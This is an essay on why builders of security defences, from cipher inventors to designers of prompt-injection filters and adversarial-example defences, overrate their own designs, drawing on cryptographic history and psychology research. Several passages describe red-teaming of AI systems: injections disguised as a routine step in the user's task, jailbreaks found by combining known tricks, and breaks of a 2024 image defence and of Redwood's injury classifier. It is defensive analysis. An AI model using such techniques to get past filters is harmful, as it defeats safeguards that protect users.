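Their cipher used two cardboard discs, one inside the other. The outer disc carried the alphabet in order and the inner disc carried it jumbled. To encipher a letter, the sender found it on the outer disc and wrote down the letter opposite it on the inner one. Before enciphering the next letter, the sender turned the inner disc until the letter just written stood opposite A. Because the disc kept turning, a codebreaker could not just count which letters appeared most often in the whole message. But the position of the disc depended only on the last letter written, which anyone who intercepted the message could see. Every letter that came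 after a Q in the enciphered message, for instance, used the same setting, so a codebreaker with a long enough message could collect those letters and count which appeared most often.

Many years later Babbage described the cipher to a friend, Dr Fitton, who agreed that it was secure. While explaining the rule, Babbage had a vague idea of how to break it. Fitton dismissed the doubt, so Babbage asked him for a test message. Babbage could not solve it at first, and proved that it did not follow the rule. Fitton's sister, who had helped to compose it, had misunderstood the instructions. By the next evening Babbage had solved both the faulty message and a corrected one.

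The cipher was just as weak when Babbage and Gilbert admired it. By the time Babbage saw this, he had practised more codebreaking, and he was also returning to the design after a long gap and explaining it to someone else. His account does not show which of these made the difference. Gilbert's agreement was weak evidence that the cipher was secure, since someone who has had the same idea is likely to have the same blind spot.

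Edgar Allan Poe complained in his 1841 magazine article *A Few Words on Secret Writing* that few people would believe how hard it is to invent a secure method of secret writing. David Kahn wrote in his history *The Codebreakers* (1967) that many intelligent people firmly but falsely believe they could invent an unbreakable cipher just by trying.

The modern version of this idea comes from the October 1998 issue of *Crypto-Gram*, in which Schneier (1998) addressed amateurs who wanted experts to look at their ciphers. He wrote that anyone, "from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer", can create an algorithm that they themselves cannot break. In *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2004) told Microsoft employees that copy protection would never work. He called Schneier's observation "Schneier's Law" and applied it to security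 systems in general. He concluded that designers can discover their mistakes only by telling as many smart people as possible how the system works and asking them to break it.

Babbage and Kahn were describing the false belief that one can make an unbreakable cipher. Schneier was describing how easy it is to make a cipher that its own maker cannot break. In his 2011 blog post *Schneier's Law*, he explains that designers go wrong when they treat their own failure to break a cipher as evidence that nobody can.

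### What a failed attack is worth

Builders who try and fail to break their own design may wrongly conclude that it is hard to break. Their failure means little unless they can recognise a weakness, and a weak cipher gives few outward signs of one. Zimmermann (1991), in *Beware of Snake Oil*, compared encryption to medicine because bad penicillin looks the same as good penicillin. A faulty spreadsheet produces wrong totals, but a weak cipher still scrambles the message and unscrambles it for the right recipient.

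Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, had learned this from his own mistake. As a student in the early 1970s, he devised a cipher that added a stream of random-looking numbers to the message. He believed it would defeat frequency analysis, the counting of common symbols, and that even government intelligence agencies could not crack it. Years later he found the same scheme in several introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking.

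Schemes of this kind fail because a computer has to generate the stream from a formula. An attacker who can guess part of the message, such as a standard greeting, can subtract the guess from the scrambled text to find the numbers the program added at that point. If the program calculates each number from the one before with a simple formula, a short run of numbers may be enough to work out the formula and the rest of the stream. The student Zimmermann had checked his design against the attack he knew about, and he was right that it resisted that one.

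A failed attempt to break a design is good evidence of its security only if the tester tried hard enough and for long enough. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes a client with no training in cryptography who wanted his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the firm broke the second version in two days, then broke a third. The fourth version survived the 40 hours of analysis in the contract, and the client went away happy. Schneier thought the client was in one way worse off than before, because the design's flaws were no longer obvious and he now had a written report that experts had failed to break it.

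Even a long and honest attempt to break a design is little evidence that it is secure if the tester can't usually break weak designs. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new designs are secure. A novice who can break only 5% of the weak ones tests all 100. About 85 of the 90 weak designs survive, as do the 10 secure ones, so a surviving design has roughly a 10% chance of being secure, about the same as before the test. If an expert who can break 90% of the weak designs tests the same 100, 9 weak designs survive, and a surviving design has about a 53% chance of being secure.

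The tester's record of breaking other systems is the best available evidence of whether that chance is 5% or 90%. This is why Schneier asks anyone who presents a system and says "I believe this is secure" what they have broken. The record has to be relevant, though. Twenty years of breaking ciphers is some evidence of a person's chances against a new cipher, but much weaker evidence of their chances against a chatbot filter.

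An expert's good record of breaking other people's designs is less reassuring when they test their own. Builders fix the flaws they notice, so the flaws left in the finished design are ones they missed. If they look again with the same ideas, they will probably miss them again. An expert who breaks 90% of other people's weak designs could break far fewer of their own, and this would not be visible in their record.

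Schneier's team partly addressed this problem when it designed Twofish, a candidate for the new US encryption standard. The team spent over 1,000 hours analysing the cipher, much of it breaking simplified versions. When a method breaks a simplified version but not the full one, the tester at least knows that the method can find some flaws. Schneier credited the cipher's strength to this analysis, not to the design, which he said anyone could have produced. He added that the team trusted its analysis only because its members had already broken many other designs.

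Products still reach the market without this kind of work. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) discusses the Open Smart Grid Protocol, a standard for electricity networks with a home-made method for checking that messages were genuine. Philipp Jovanovic and Samuel Neves recovered its secret key with 13 queries in their simplest attack, and with 4 queries and about 33 million simple operations in a more sophisticated one. Because the system derived its encryption key from the same secret, the attacks also exposed the contents of messages.

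### The Dunning-Kruger explanation

In his 2011 post, Schneier described his law as an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, named after two psychologists who argued in 1999 that people who are bad at a task also lack the skill to notice. In their four studies, participants who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic did better, on average, than only 12% of participants, but guessed that they had done better than 62%.

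Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller pointed out in 2002 that a gap like this can appear even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging themselves. If everyone guesses that they are at the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, will overrate themselves by 50 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, will underrate themselves by 26. Krueger and Mueller also noted that bad luck puts some people in the bottom quarter, and their guesses look less accurate than they are because they usually do better. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared intelligence scores with people's own estimates, using methods meant to avoid these problems, and found little sign of the effect.

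This explanation accounts less easily for one of Dunning and Kruger's original findings, that improving participants' skills made them better at recognising their own limitations.

Schneier's law does not depend on how the dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect ends, because it requires only that builders fix the flaws they can see. The law applies even to the best cryptographers, and Babbage had the impression that cleverer people were more convinced their own ciphers were unbreakable, which is the opposite of what the Dunning-Kruger effect would predict.

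Zimmermann's experience suggests a plainer explanation for many amateur failures, which is that the builders had not read the academic literature. In the early 1990s he found that most of the commercial encryption packages he examined used the US government's standard cipher in its weakest mode, which the government itself advised against for messages. Several of the programmers told him they had never heard of the better modes. Many were competent software engineers, but weak encryption appears to work perfectly well, so they received no sign that anything was wrong.

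### Testing where the idea should work

Experienced builders who know the literature can still test the wrong things. The best-known experiment on this habit is in Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them each time whether their set fitted the rule, and asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

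The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A typical student guessed that the numbers had to go up in twos, tried 6, 8, 10 and was told that it fitted. The student could go on to test similar triples, such as 20, 22, 24, without ever being told that one didn't fit. Only six students got the rule right the first time they announced one, while 22 announced a wrong rule first and one never announced a rule.

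The six successful students tried an average of 8 sets before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for those who got it wrong. For each set that fitted the idea they had in mind, the successful students tried about 1.8 that did not, compared with about 0.24 for the others. Of the 22 who were wrong, 18 announced a rule that included the first idea they had written down. After Wason told students that their rule was incorrect, more than half of the next sets they tried still fitted it.

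Wason took this as a failure to look for evidence against one's own idea. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, gave a more charitable account. They argued that people follow a positive test strategy, testing cases where their idea predicts a yes. This can be a good way to discover that an idea is wrong, but it could not work in Wason's experiment, because every set that goes up in twos is also in increasing order. If Wason's rule had been narrower, such as consecutive even numbers, only positive tests would have revealed the mistake. A student who believed in "going up in twos" could have tried 1, 3, 5 and learned at once that the idea was wrong.

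Klayman and Ha give the example of an astrophysicist with a theory about which stars have planets. Suppose that 50 stars out of 1,000 have planets, and that the theory picks out 50 stars but is right about only 25 of them. Checking a star that the theory picks has a 50% chance of revealing an error, while checking one of the other 950 has a 2.6% chance (25 in 950). When the feature being looked for is rare, positive testing, which means checking the cases a theory picks, is a much quicker way to find out that the theory is wrong.

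Successful attacks are also rare among all the messages that somebody could send to a chatbot. A builder who tested a filter on random ordinary messages would waste nearly all of the effort, so it makes sense to test messages that look like attacks. But the builder's idea of an attack is usually too narrow. Suppose the builder thinks of a prompt injection as a message that tells the model to ignore its instructions, tries fifty wordings of that message, and finds that the filter blocks them all. Like Wason's students, the builder has an idea that is correct but incomplete, and more tests of the same kind cannot show what it leaves out. It leaves out, for example, the injections that Nasr and colleagues found so effective, which are written to look like a routine step in the user's own task.

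Klayman and Ha also describe a version of Wason's task that people found much easier. Ryan Tweney and colleagues (1980) kept the same rule but labelled each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of answering yes or no. Participants treated these as two rules to discover, and tested each one with cases they expected to fit. They tried to refute their ideas even less often than people usually do, but found the rule far more often. The equivalent for a builder would be to study what successful attacks have in common, rather than treating them only as whatever the filter misses.

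A numbers puzzle is very different from real security work. The students could not see how the rule worked, while builders can inspect every part of their defence. The students also got a truthful answer each time, whereas a builder may wrongly conclude that the defence worked when the attack program only got stuck.

In experiments published in the 1990s, Barbee Teasley, Laura Leventhal and colleagues found that software testers mostly tried inputs that the program was supposed to handle, and neglected those it was supposed to reject. Someone with this habit would check a booking form with plenty of ordinary dates, and might never enter 31 February. Security builders face a harder version of the problem because, unlike these testers, they have no description from which they could work out which instructions are malicious.

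### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Builders who publish a defence also argue that it should work, and people judge their own arguments leniently. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016) by tricking people into reviewing their own arguments. They gave 237 online participants five short logic puzzles and asked them to choose an answer to each and explain why. The participants then saw the puzzles again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from someone else, and could change their own answers.

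For one puzzle, participants saw their own answer and explanation presented as another person's, and were told that they had originally chosen a different answer. When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53% said they had noticed it. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when their original answer was wrong (66%) than when it was right (41%), so they were not simply being contrary.

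A second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier stage in which participants gave a quick answer on instinct, which they then had to justify and could change. Writing a justification helped little, since they changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants later saw their own arguments presented as a stranger's, and those who missed the trick rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. On the puzzle with the switch, the share of these participants with the correct answer rose from 43% to 64%.

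For a builder, that middle stage corresponds to writing the part of the paper that explains why the defence is secure. If builders are like these participants, they will mostly come up with reasons for what they already think.

The experiments are limited evidence about builders. Participants spent about ten minutes on the task for 70 cents and lost nothing by being wrong. Those who had answered correctly were also more likely to notice the switch, so the results apply more to weaker reasoners than to stronger ones. And participants judged an argument already on the screen, while an attacker has to find a flaw that no one has pointed out.

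The trick made participants believe both that the argument was someone else's and that they had given a different answer, so they disagreed with its conclusion from the start. Trouche and colleagues think the disagreement matters most, because earlier research found that people examine an argument only superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. That would explain why Fitton, who had not designed the cipher but already agreed that it was secure, was no help to Babbage. A colleague who admires a defence may review it about as superficially as its builder did.

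### Knowledge, skill and distance

Nasr and colleagues, who are experienced attackers, advise academic researchers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, because whoever proposes a defence is often in the best position to find its weaknesses. The builder knows the components, the compromises and the cases that gave trouble during development. An outsider has to reconstruct all this from a paper, and may not have the code.

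Carlini, who worked on the same study, writes in *Why I attack* (2024) that the only way to find an exploit is to understand the system better than the person who built it. He reasons that builders presumably do not know of any exploits, so someone who understands the system less well will not find any either.

These views are compatible if the builder knows more at the start and the attacker knows more by the end. But Carlini's version is too strong. The people in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues beat every challenge without knowing what defence they faced, and FAR.AI found dozens of jailbreaks by randomly combining known tricks, which took no understanding. Knowledge still helps, though, since the program that attacked MELON did better once it had full details of the defence.

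Knowing how a system works doesn't make someone good at attacking it. Zimmermann knew everything about his student cipher and lacked only a technique from an introductory textbook. Schneier tells a story about an amateur who kept bringing his cipher to a cryptographer. The amateur knew the design better than anyone, but the cryptographer broke it each time, and the amateur patched it and returned. Eventually the cryptographer laid out three envelopes, each containing a different attack on the latest version. He told the amateur to take one and not to come back until he had discovered the other two, and never heard from him again.

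A builder knows what each part of a defence is meant to do, which makes it harder to notice what else the part does. Newcomers don't share the builder's assumptions, but this achieves little without knowledge of the defence and skill at breaking such systems, and a newcomer may lack both. Newcomers can learn how a published defence works fairly quickly by reading the paper and experimenting with the code, and someone new to the project may already be an expert at breaking similar systems. Someone new to the whole field usually isn't, and becoming one takes years.

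Cryptographers have long agreed that experience in breaking codes is valuable. In 1991 Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, told Zimmermann that he would never trust an encryption algorithm from anyone who had not first spent a long time cracking codes. Zimmermann replied that almost nobody in commercial cryptography met that standard, and Snow said that this made the agency's job much easier. Zimmermann did not meet it either. He built PGP from published algorithms that other cryptographers had already examined. He wrote that he was less certain of its security than he had once been of the cipher he designed as a student, and he thought greater certainty would have been a bad sign.

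Few people are both skilled at attacking defences and not involved in the design. Carlini says he has co-authored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than the rest of the field combined. If he is even roughly right, most builders in that field had little chance of finding a practised attacker to examine their work before publication.

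## Attachment to one's own work and the pull of sunk cost

Some builders miss a flaw they are capable of finding, and they may do so by not looking for it or by explaining away the evidence. In an 1890 article in *Science*, the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin described how this happens to scientists. Once someone has thought of an original explanation that seems satisfactory, he wrote, "affection for his intellectual child springs into existence". The scientist then dwells on facts that fit the theory, neglects those that don't, and stretches both theory and facts to make them match. Chamberlin thought this was unconscious, so a scientist could sincerely call a theory tentative while treating it as a favourite.

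His remedy was to think of every reasonable explanation at the start. He argued that a scientist who was the parent of a whole family of theories would be less likely to favour one child.

Chamberlin relied on his own observation and ran no experiments. Psychologists have since studied four tendencies that could each produce the behaviour he described. People often confuse them, but they have different causes.

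### Four tendencies

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it, whatever its prospects. Escalation of commitment is putting more into a failing course of action that one chose. An ownership effect is valuing something more highly because one made it. Motivated reasoning is judging evidence more leniently when it supports the conclusion one wants.

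In practice, the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what would make the builder behave differently.

| Tendency | What the builder does | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost effect | Keeps working on the design because of the time or money already spent | Having spent less |
| Escalation of commitment | Puts more into a failing design | Somebody else having chosen the design |
| Ownership effect | Rates the design too highly, even before any sign of failure | Somebody else having made the design |
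| Motivated reasoning | Accepts good test results quickly and questions bad ones | Not minding which result is true |

A builder can be attached to their own work without feeling the pull of sunk cost, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who inherits a half-finished filter from a colleague may take no pride in its design but keep going because the company has already spent so much on it. Someone who thought of a filter this morning may already be too fond of it, despite having spent almost nothing.

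### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the sunk cost effect with real money at a university theatre in Ohio. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15, or a discounted $13 or $8. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted how many tickets the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Everyone's ticket was equally good by then, so the price they had paid should have made no difference.

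This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The groups were small, and the differences reached statistical significance only because Arkes and Blumer used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

Their questionnaires produced much larger effects. They asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of the 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the research money. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing and that an employee had suggested using $1 million to develop such a plane. Only 10 said they would spend the money.

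Arkes and Blumer worried that the second group might have expected a $1 million plane to be a poor one, so they repeated the question with $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 said yes. But neither version offered the first group's bargain of a $10 million plane for about $1 million. Finishing something is usually cheaper than starting it, and some of the 41 may have been responding sensibly to that. This probably explains only part of the difference, though, because the rival's better plane made the bargain a poor one.

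Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups of students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, which bears more directly on how builders judge their own defences. Those who had already spent the money put it at 41% on average, and those who had not put it at 34%. Some of this gap could also be reasonable, since a nearly finished plane is more likely to fly. But if it is partly a sunk cost effect, then people who have spent a lot on a project become more confident that it will work, as well as more willing to continue it.

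Learning about sunk cost did not seem to make students less prone to it. Students imagined having to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, one more expensive and the other more enjoyable. About a third chose the expensive one, whether or not they had taken economics. One of the groups had covered sunk cost that term, in lectures and in their textbook. Builders who know about sunk cost may therefore be no less prone to it when judging their own defences.

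### Responsibility for a failing choice

Arkes and Blumer found only modest evidence that personal involvement strengthens the sunk cost effect. Of the students who imagined running the company that was building the plane, 85% would have finished it, compared with 64% of those who read about the company in the third person. A similar change to the ski trip question made no difference.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) focused his experiment on responsibility. He asked 240 business students to play a financial manager at a company with falling income. Half chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should receive $10 million for development. The other half read that someone else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

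Students who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it about $13 million of the new money on average. The other three groups, whose division was succeeding or had been chosen by someone else, gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million. In a later review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, Staw (1981) explained how this can become a cycle. People who have suffered a setback can often recover their losses by committing more to the same course, and if that fails too, they have more to recover.

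Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave Staw's scenario to 365 people, about one and a half times his sample. Their participants put more money into whichever product was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. FORRT, an open-science group, lists that failed replication and one mixed result under *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in its database of replications. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study that fixed its methods before collecting data, found partial support for Staw's claims. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021), which used the methods of experimental economics, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they were responsible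 for the original investment.

Staw had asked the responsible students to write a short justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues left this out of their failed replication because writing it might have improved participants' memory of the information, which would have confused the results. That was reasonable, but a builder who publishes a defence has written a justification many pages long and put their name on it, so the original experiment is closer to their situation than the replication is.

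Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) combined over 35 years of research in a meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. They called escalation one of the most robust and costly decision errors studied in organisational research. They grouped its possible causes into features of the project, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressures and the structure of the organisation, so attachment to one's own choices is only part of the explanation. Many of the studies were role-plays with imaginary money, and journals have tended to prefer positive results, so the true effect is probably smaller than the published average.

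Even people who do escalate may have other reasons. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, argue that bad news makes people want to take some action, whatever it is. A builder whose defence has just broken may release a patch because it feels like doing something, while withdrawing the claim feels like giving up. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, reports three preregistered studies in which people persisted mainly to protect their reputation and relationships. They escalated less when they had no audience and no obligation to others. If that is right, a builder might readily abandon a weak design in private but defend it after publication, more for career rewards than out of affection for the work.

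### Valuing what one made

Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named the IKEA effect in a 2012 paper, after the furniture company whose customers assemble their own purchases. In one experiment, they gave some participants a plain storage box to assemble and others an identical box already assembled, then asked how much they would pay to keep it. Those who had assembled the box bid an average of $0.78, compared with $0.48 for the others.

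A second experiment used origami, which most people do badly. Participants who had folded a paper frog or crane bid about $0.23 for their own. Other people bid about $0.05 for the same amateur creations and about $0.27 for ones that experts had folded, so the amateurs valued their own work almost as highly as others valued the experts' work. The amateurs also expected others to share their opinion. This is the more worrying mistake for a defence builder, because someone who thinks any sensible person would be equally impressed by a design has less reason to ask a stranger to check it than someone who knows they are fond of it.

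The effect has held up better than Staw's. Marko Sarstedt, Doreen Neubert and Kati Barth found it again in 2017 with a different set-up. In 2018, Lauren Marsh, Patricia Kanngiesser and Bruce Hood reported that five- and six-year-olds valued their own creations more than identical ones, although three- and four-year-olds did not. But the sums are tiny and the objects are harmless. A paper frog is worth whatever its owner thinks it is worth, whereas test results can show a builder that a filter doesn't stop an attack.

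Norton and his co-authors also found that the effect disappeared when people took apart what they had built, or never finished it. This suggests that ownership influences builders most before anyone breaks their defence, when they are deciding how hard to test it, and less after a break, when escalation becomes possible.

### Checking only the bad news

Peter Ditto and David Lopez ran an experiment in 1992 that resembles a builder reading test results. They asked students to test their own saliva with a strip of paper, supposedly for an enzyme condition. The paper was ordinary and never changed colour, which some students believed was good news and others believed was bad news. Those who thought it was bad news waited longer before accepting that the test had finished, and were more likely to repeat it.

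Checking surprising results is good practice, but a builder who checks only the unwelcome ones can bias the evaluation in favour of the defence, even if every correction is right. Suppose a builder runs 100 attacks on a filter, and mistakes in the test code make 10 of them look stronger than they are and 10 look weaker. The builder investigates the attacks that succeed and fixes the 10 that look too strong. Nobody investigates the attacks that failed, so the other 10 mistakes stay in the published result.

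Several builders of image defences were in this position in 2018, when they counted stuck attack programs as successes for the defence. If the same programs had unexpectedly broken the defence, the builders would probably have checked the code line by line. But unskilled testing would explain the mistake equally well. The best evidence of motivated reasoning would be which results the builders re-checked during development, and no record of that exists.

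### The same flaw on the first day and after six months

Imagine a builder with an idea for a new filter. On the first day, a colleague points out that an attacker could get past it by writing a malicious instruction as a routine step in the user's task. The builder thinks a repair has about a 20% chance of working, and knows of another idea with a 30% chance of producing a good filter. Either would take six months to develop. The builder drops the first idea, having lost a day.

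Now suppose nobody notices the same flaw until the builder has spent six months on the filter. The code works, the paper is nearly finished, and a student's thesis depends on the filter. An attacker can use the flaw just as easily as on the first day, but the builder decides to try to repair it.

Continuing to repair the filter can be reasonable, even though it looks like the sunk cost effect. The repair would take perhaps two weeks, because the rest of the filter exists, while the other idea would take six months. A 20% chance of success for two weeks' work is a better bet than a 30% chance for six months' work. If we value a working filter equally either way, the other idea offers about 2.5 percentage points of success per two weeks of work, so a two-week repair is worth trying as long as its chance of working is above about 2.5%. The builder can therefore reasonably persist for much longer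 than an outsider might expect.

The past six months matter here only because they left less work to do. They are not evidence that the repair will succeed. If the builder's estimate of success rises from 20% to 50% between the two versions of the story, and nobody has learned anything new about the flaw, the investment has distorted the builder's judgement, as it may have done for the students who estimated the plane's chances.

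The thought experiment also shows that deciding whether to keep working on a defence is separate from deciding what to claim about it. A builder who gives a repair a 5% chance of working can sensibly spend two weeks on it, but can't sensibly announce it as a fix. How much the builder has invested can affect whether another attempt is worthwhile, but it should not affect how strong a claim they make afterwards.

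People can also give up too early. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, point out that researchers have paid far more attention to sticking with a failing course than to abandoning a good one. If machine learning researchers had dropped every method after a disappointing result, they might have dropped adversarial training, which has the best record of any image defence.

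### Three breaks at one conference

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted a paper on a defence against adversarial examples. Carlini (2024) tested the defence and reports in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that it failed.

The builders' attack code used the smoother-step technique from the 2018 attacks where it was not needed, which discarded information that would have helped the attack. Carlini changed one line to remove the technique, and the defence's accuracy fell to 0%.

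Carlini told the builders, who replied that the public version of their code was incomplete and released another. The new version included a rounding step that the paper did not describe. This time the technique was needed, and the builders had not used it. He added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defence a second time.

The builders then told him that this version was incomplete too, and needed another adjustment to work on one of the image collections in the paper. They did not supply it for six weeks. Carlini emailed them six times and asked the conference's organisers to help, then published his account. Later that month the builders sent a third version, which changed about 300 lines. Carlini disabled one line and broke the defence again.

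This looks like escalation of commitment, because the builders chose the design, received bad news about it and then put more work into it, making more changes each time. The sunk cost effect fits less well, because Carlini's account does not show whether they would have behaved differently if the paper had taken a month instead of a year. An ownership effect might explain why they did not find the problem before publishing, but that is hard to test afterwards.

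The builders' explanations are the best evidence for motivated reasoning. They said they had left the extra component out of the paper because it was not fundamental to the method and space was short. Carlini pointed out that if the defence needs the component, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't, the defence was already broken without it. The paper had also reported that the defence was 83% accurate normally and 94% accurate under attack. The builders treated this warning sign as a benefit, explaining that the defence removed noise from the images and so improved accuracy. But their attack was very weak, since leaving the images alone would have lowered accuracy more.

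There may be a more innocent explanation. Researchers often introduce mistakes when they tidy their code for release, and Carlini accepts that the first release could have been buggy for this reason. The builders may have remembered, correctly, that their private version had more parts, and they may have had other work to do during those six weeks. Spending a few days on a patch is also a much smaller loss than withdrawing a paper from a leading conference, so by the reasoning in the thought experiment, trying one was sensible.

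How long builders can plausibly blame the release rather than the defence itself depends on how often mistakes in the code would cause a sound defence to break. Suppose the builders were 80% sure at first that their defence was sound, and that a simple attack would break a given release 20% of the time if the defence was sound and 90% of the time if it was not. They should then have been about 47% sure after the first break, 16% after the second and 4% after the third. These figures are invented, and they treat the breaks as fully independent, which they are not, but they illustrate why blaming the release was reasonable after the first break and very hard to justify after the third.

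The published figures also count against this reading. The paper reported higher accuracy under attack than without it, and a check with a plain grey image shows that no classifier could reach the robust accuracy it reported. Both results appeared before anyone could have downloaded the code, so the builders' own experiments already used the weak attack.

This account comes from the attacker, who says he was tired of the dispute, and it gives the builders' side only in his summary. But anyone can run the code, so the three breaks are much better established than any conclusion about what the builders were thinking.

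### Builders who withdrew their own claim

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, responded very differently when its own classifier turned out to be weak. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested on a simple task whether adversarial training could make a system almost never fail. One language model received three sentences of a story and wrote the next. The classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character suffered a new injury or an existing injury got worse.

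The builders trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story extracts, then hired people to write extracts that would fool it, and trained it on those too. They also built the attackers a tool that listed possible replacements for each word in an extract, sorted by how much each replacement would lower the chance of the classifier flagging the extract.

About 2.4% of the unfiltered continuations contained an injury. The first version of the classifier reduced this to 0.003%, an estimate based on only two failures in a test set of about 100,000 extracts. Adversarial training did not measurably improve results on ordinary stories, where the estimated rate was 0.002% with a wide margin of error. It did make the classifier harder to attack. The hired attackers using the tool needed 26 minutes to find each failure, up from 13.

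Redwood's announcement presented this as progress towards reliable systems. A reader soon replied that doubling the attackers' time did not improve robustness much. One of the builders agreed that he had hoped for more, but still thought the classifier was quite robust compared with most machine-learning models. He guessed that an unassisted person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure, and invited people to try.

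After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave a 0.10% chance that the passage described an injury, low enough to let it through.

The builders reported this in a follow-up later that year. They wrote that they had fallen well short of their aim and that the first announcement had been too positive in tone, and they added a note to the original saying so. They also reported that the classifier had not properly learned from the attacks they trained it on. At an ordinary threshold, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks as harmless, although most contained an injury.

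The case includes one of the few recorded forecasts by a defence's builder. The forecast was several hours without the tool, but the result was 40 minutes with it, so the two are hard to compare. In an informal experiment reported in the paper, the tool made attackers 10 times faster, which would imply nearly seven hours without it. A later comparison found that it made the hired attackers only twice as fast, which would imply 80 minutes. The builders thought the tool probably gave a larger advantage on blatant failures like this one, so the forecast could have been about right or several times too optimistic.

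If the later comparison is more reliable, they had also been too optimistic about their own attack tool. An ownership effect would predict this, but an informal test with a few enthusiastic users would produce the same error.

The builders did not hide the bad result, since their first announcement included the times of 13 and 26 minutes, but at first they gave it too little weight. This is the kind of mistake that motivated reasoning produces, and Chamberlin would have recognised it. They did not try to rescue the classifier with patches. They listed several likely improvements, such as training on blatant injuries instead of the ambiguous ones that the hired attackers had mostly written, and then ended the project. One of them explained that making the changes would have meant almost starting again, and that they expected to learn faster from simpler tasks. This is how a builder who ignored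 sunk cost would reason.

The team still called adversarial training one of the most promising approaches. It argued that its own mistakes could explain the poor result, so the project was weak evidence against the method as a whole. An unsympathetic reader could see this as escalation on a larger scale, with one failed project leading to more of the same method. The 2024 builders made a similar argument, but Redwood's is more convincing because its team named the mistakes, published the failures and stopped claiming success while it looked for something better.

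Redwood also risked fairly little by admitting failure. It had no customers relying on the classifier, and some readers praised the correction. Neither case is much evidence of how often builders behave this way, because a builder who quietly abandons a weak defence leaves no record. The first case became public because an attacker was frustrated enough to write about it, and the second because the builders were unusually open.

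### How far the experiments apply

The people in these experiments were mostly students and online volunteers who made a single decision about an imaginary company or a box. People who build defences have more at stake, which could make their attachment stronger, but they also know far more about the subject and get repeated feedback from tests. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters more.

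Builders mostly spend time on their defences, while the best-known sunk cost experiments concern money. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) revisited a 2001 study by Dilip Soman, who had found that people are less influenced by time they have already spent than by money. If that carries over to research, a builder might feel less bound by six months of unpaid evenings than by a large grant.

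Outside attackers have sunk costs too. Someone who has spent two months on a defence that won't break may keep going after success has become very unlikely, or may stretch the threat model until something counts as a break. In 2019, Robert Gutzwiller, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues reported signs of two biases in professional red teamers, people whom organisations pay to attack their systems. The red teamers seemed to favour evidence for what they already believed, which is called confirmation bias, and to cling to first impressions. The researchers studied what a small group said aloud while attacking a network, and did not measure sunk cost directly. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, has since funded work on whether defenders can exploit such biases.

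Attachment affects attackers and builders differently. An attacker who refuses to give up makes more attempts, which wastes time if the defence is sound and exposes the flaw if it isn't. A builder who refuses to give up adds patches, and each one removes the last visible sign that something is wrong. One stubborn attacker also matters less, because others can try the same defence without having failed at it before. Usually only the builders can correct their published claim, and they have the most invested in it.

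## The rewards for publishing a defence and for breaking one

Builders can also have practical reasons not to look for flaws. A defence that seems to work can earn them a paper, a prize or a product launch, while finding that it fails usually earns them much less. This difference in reward could weaken a builder's tests even if they feel no attachment to the design.

### Carlini's argument

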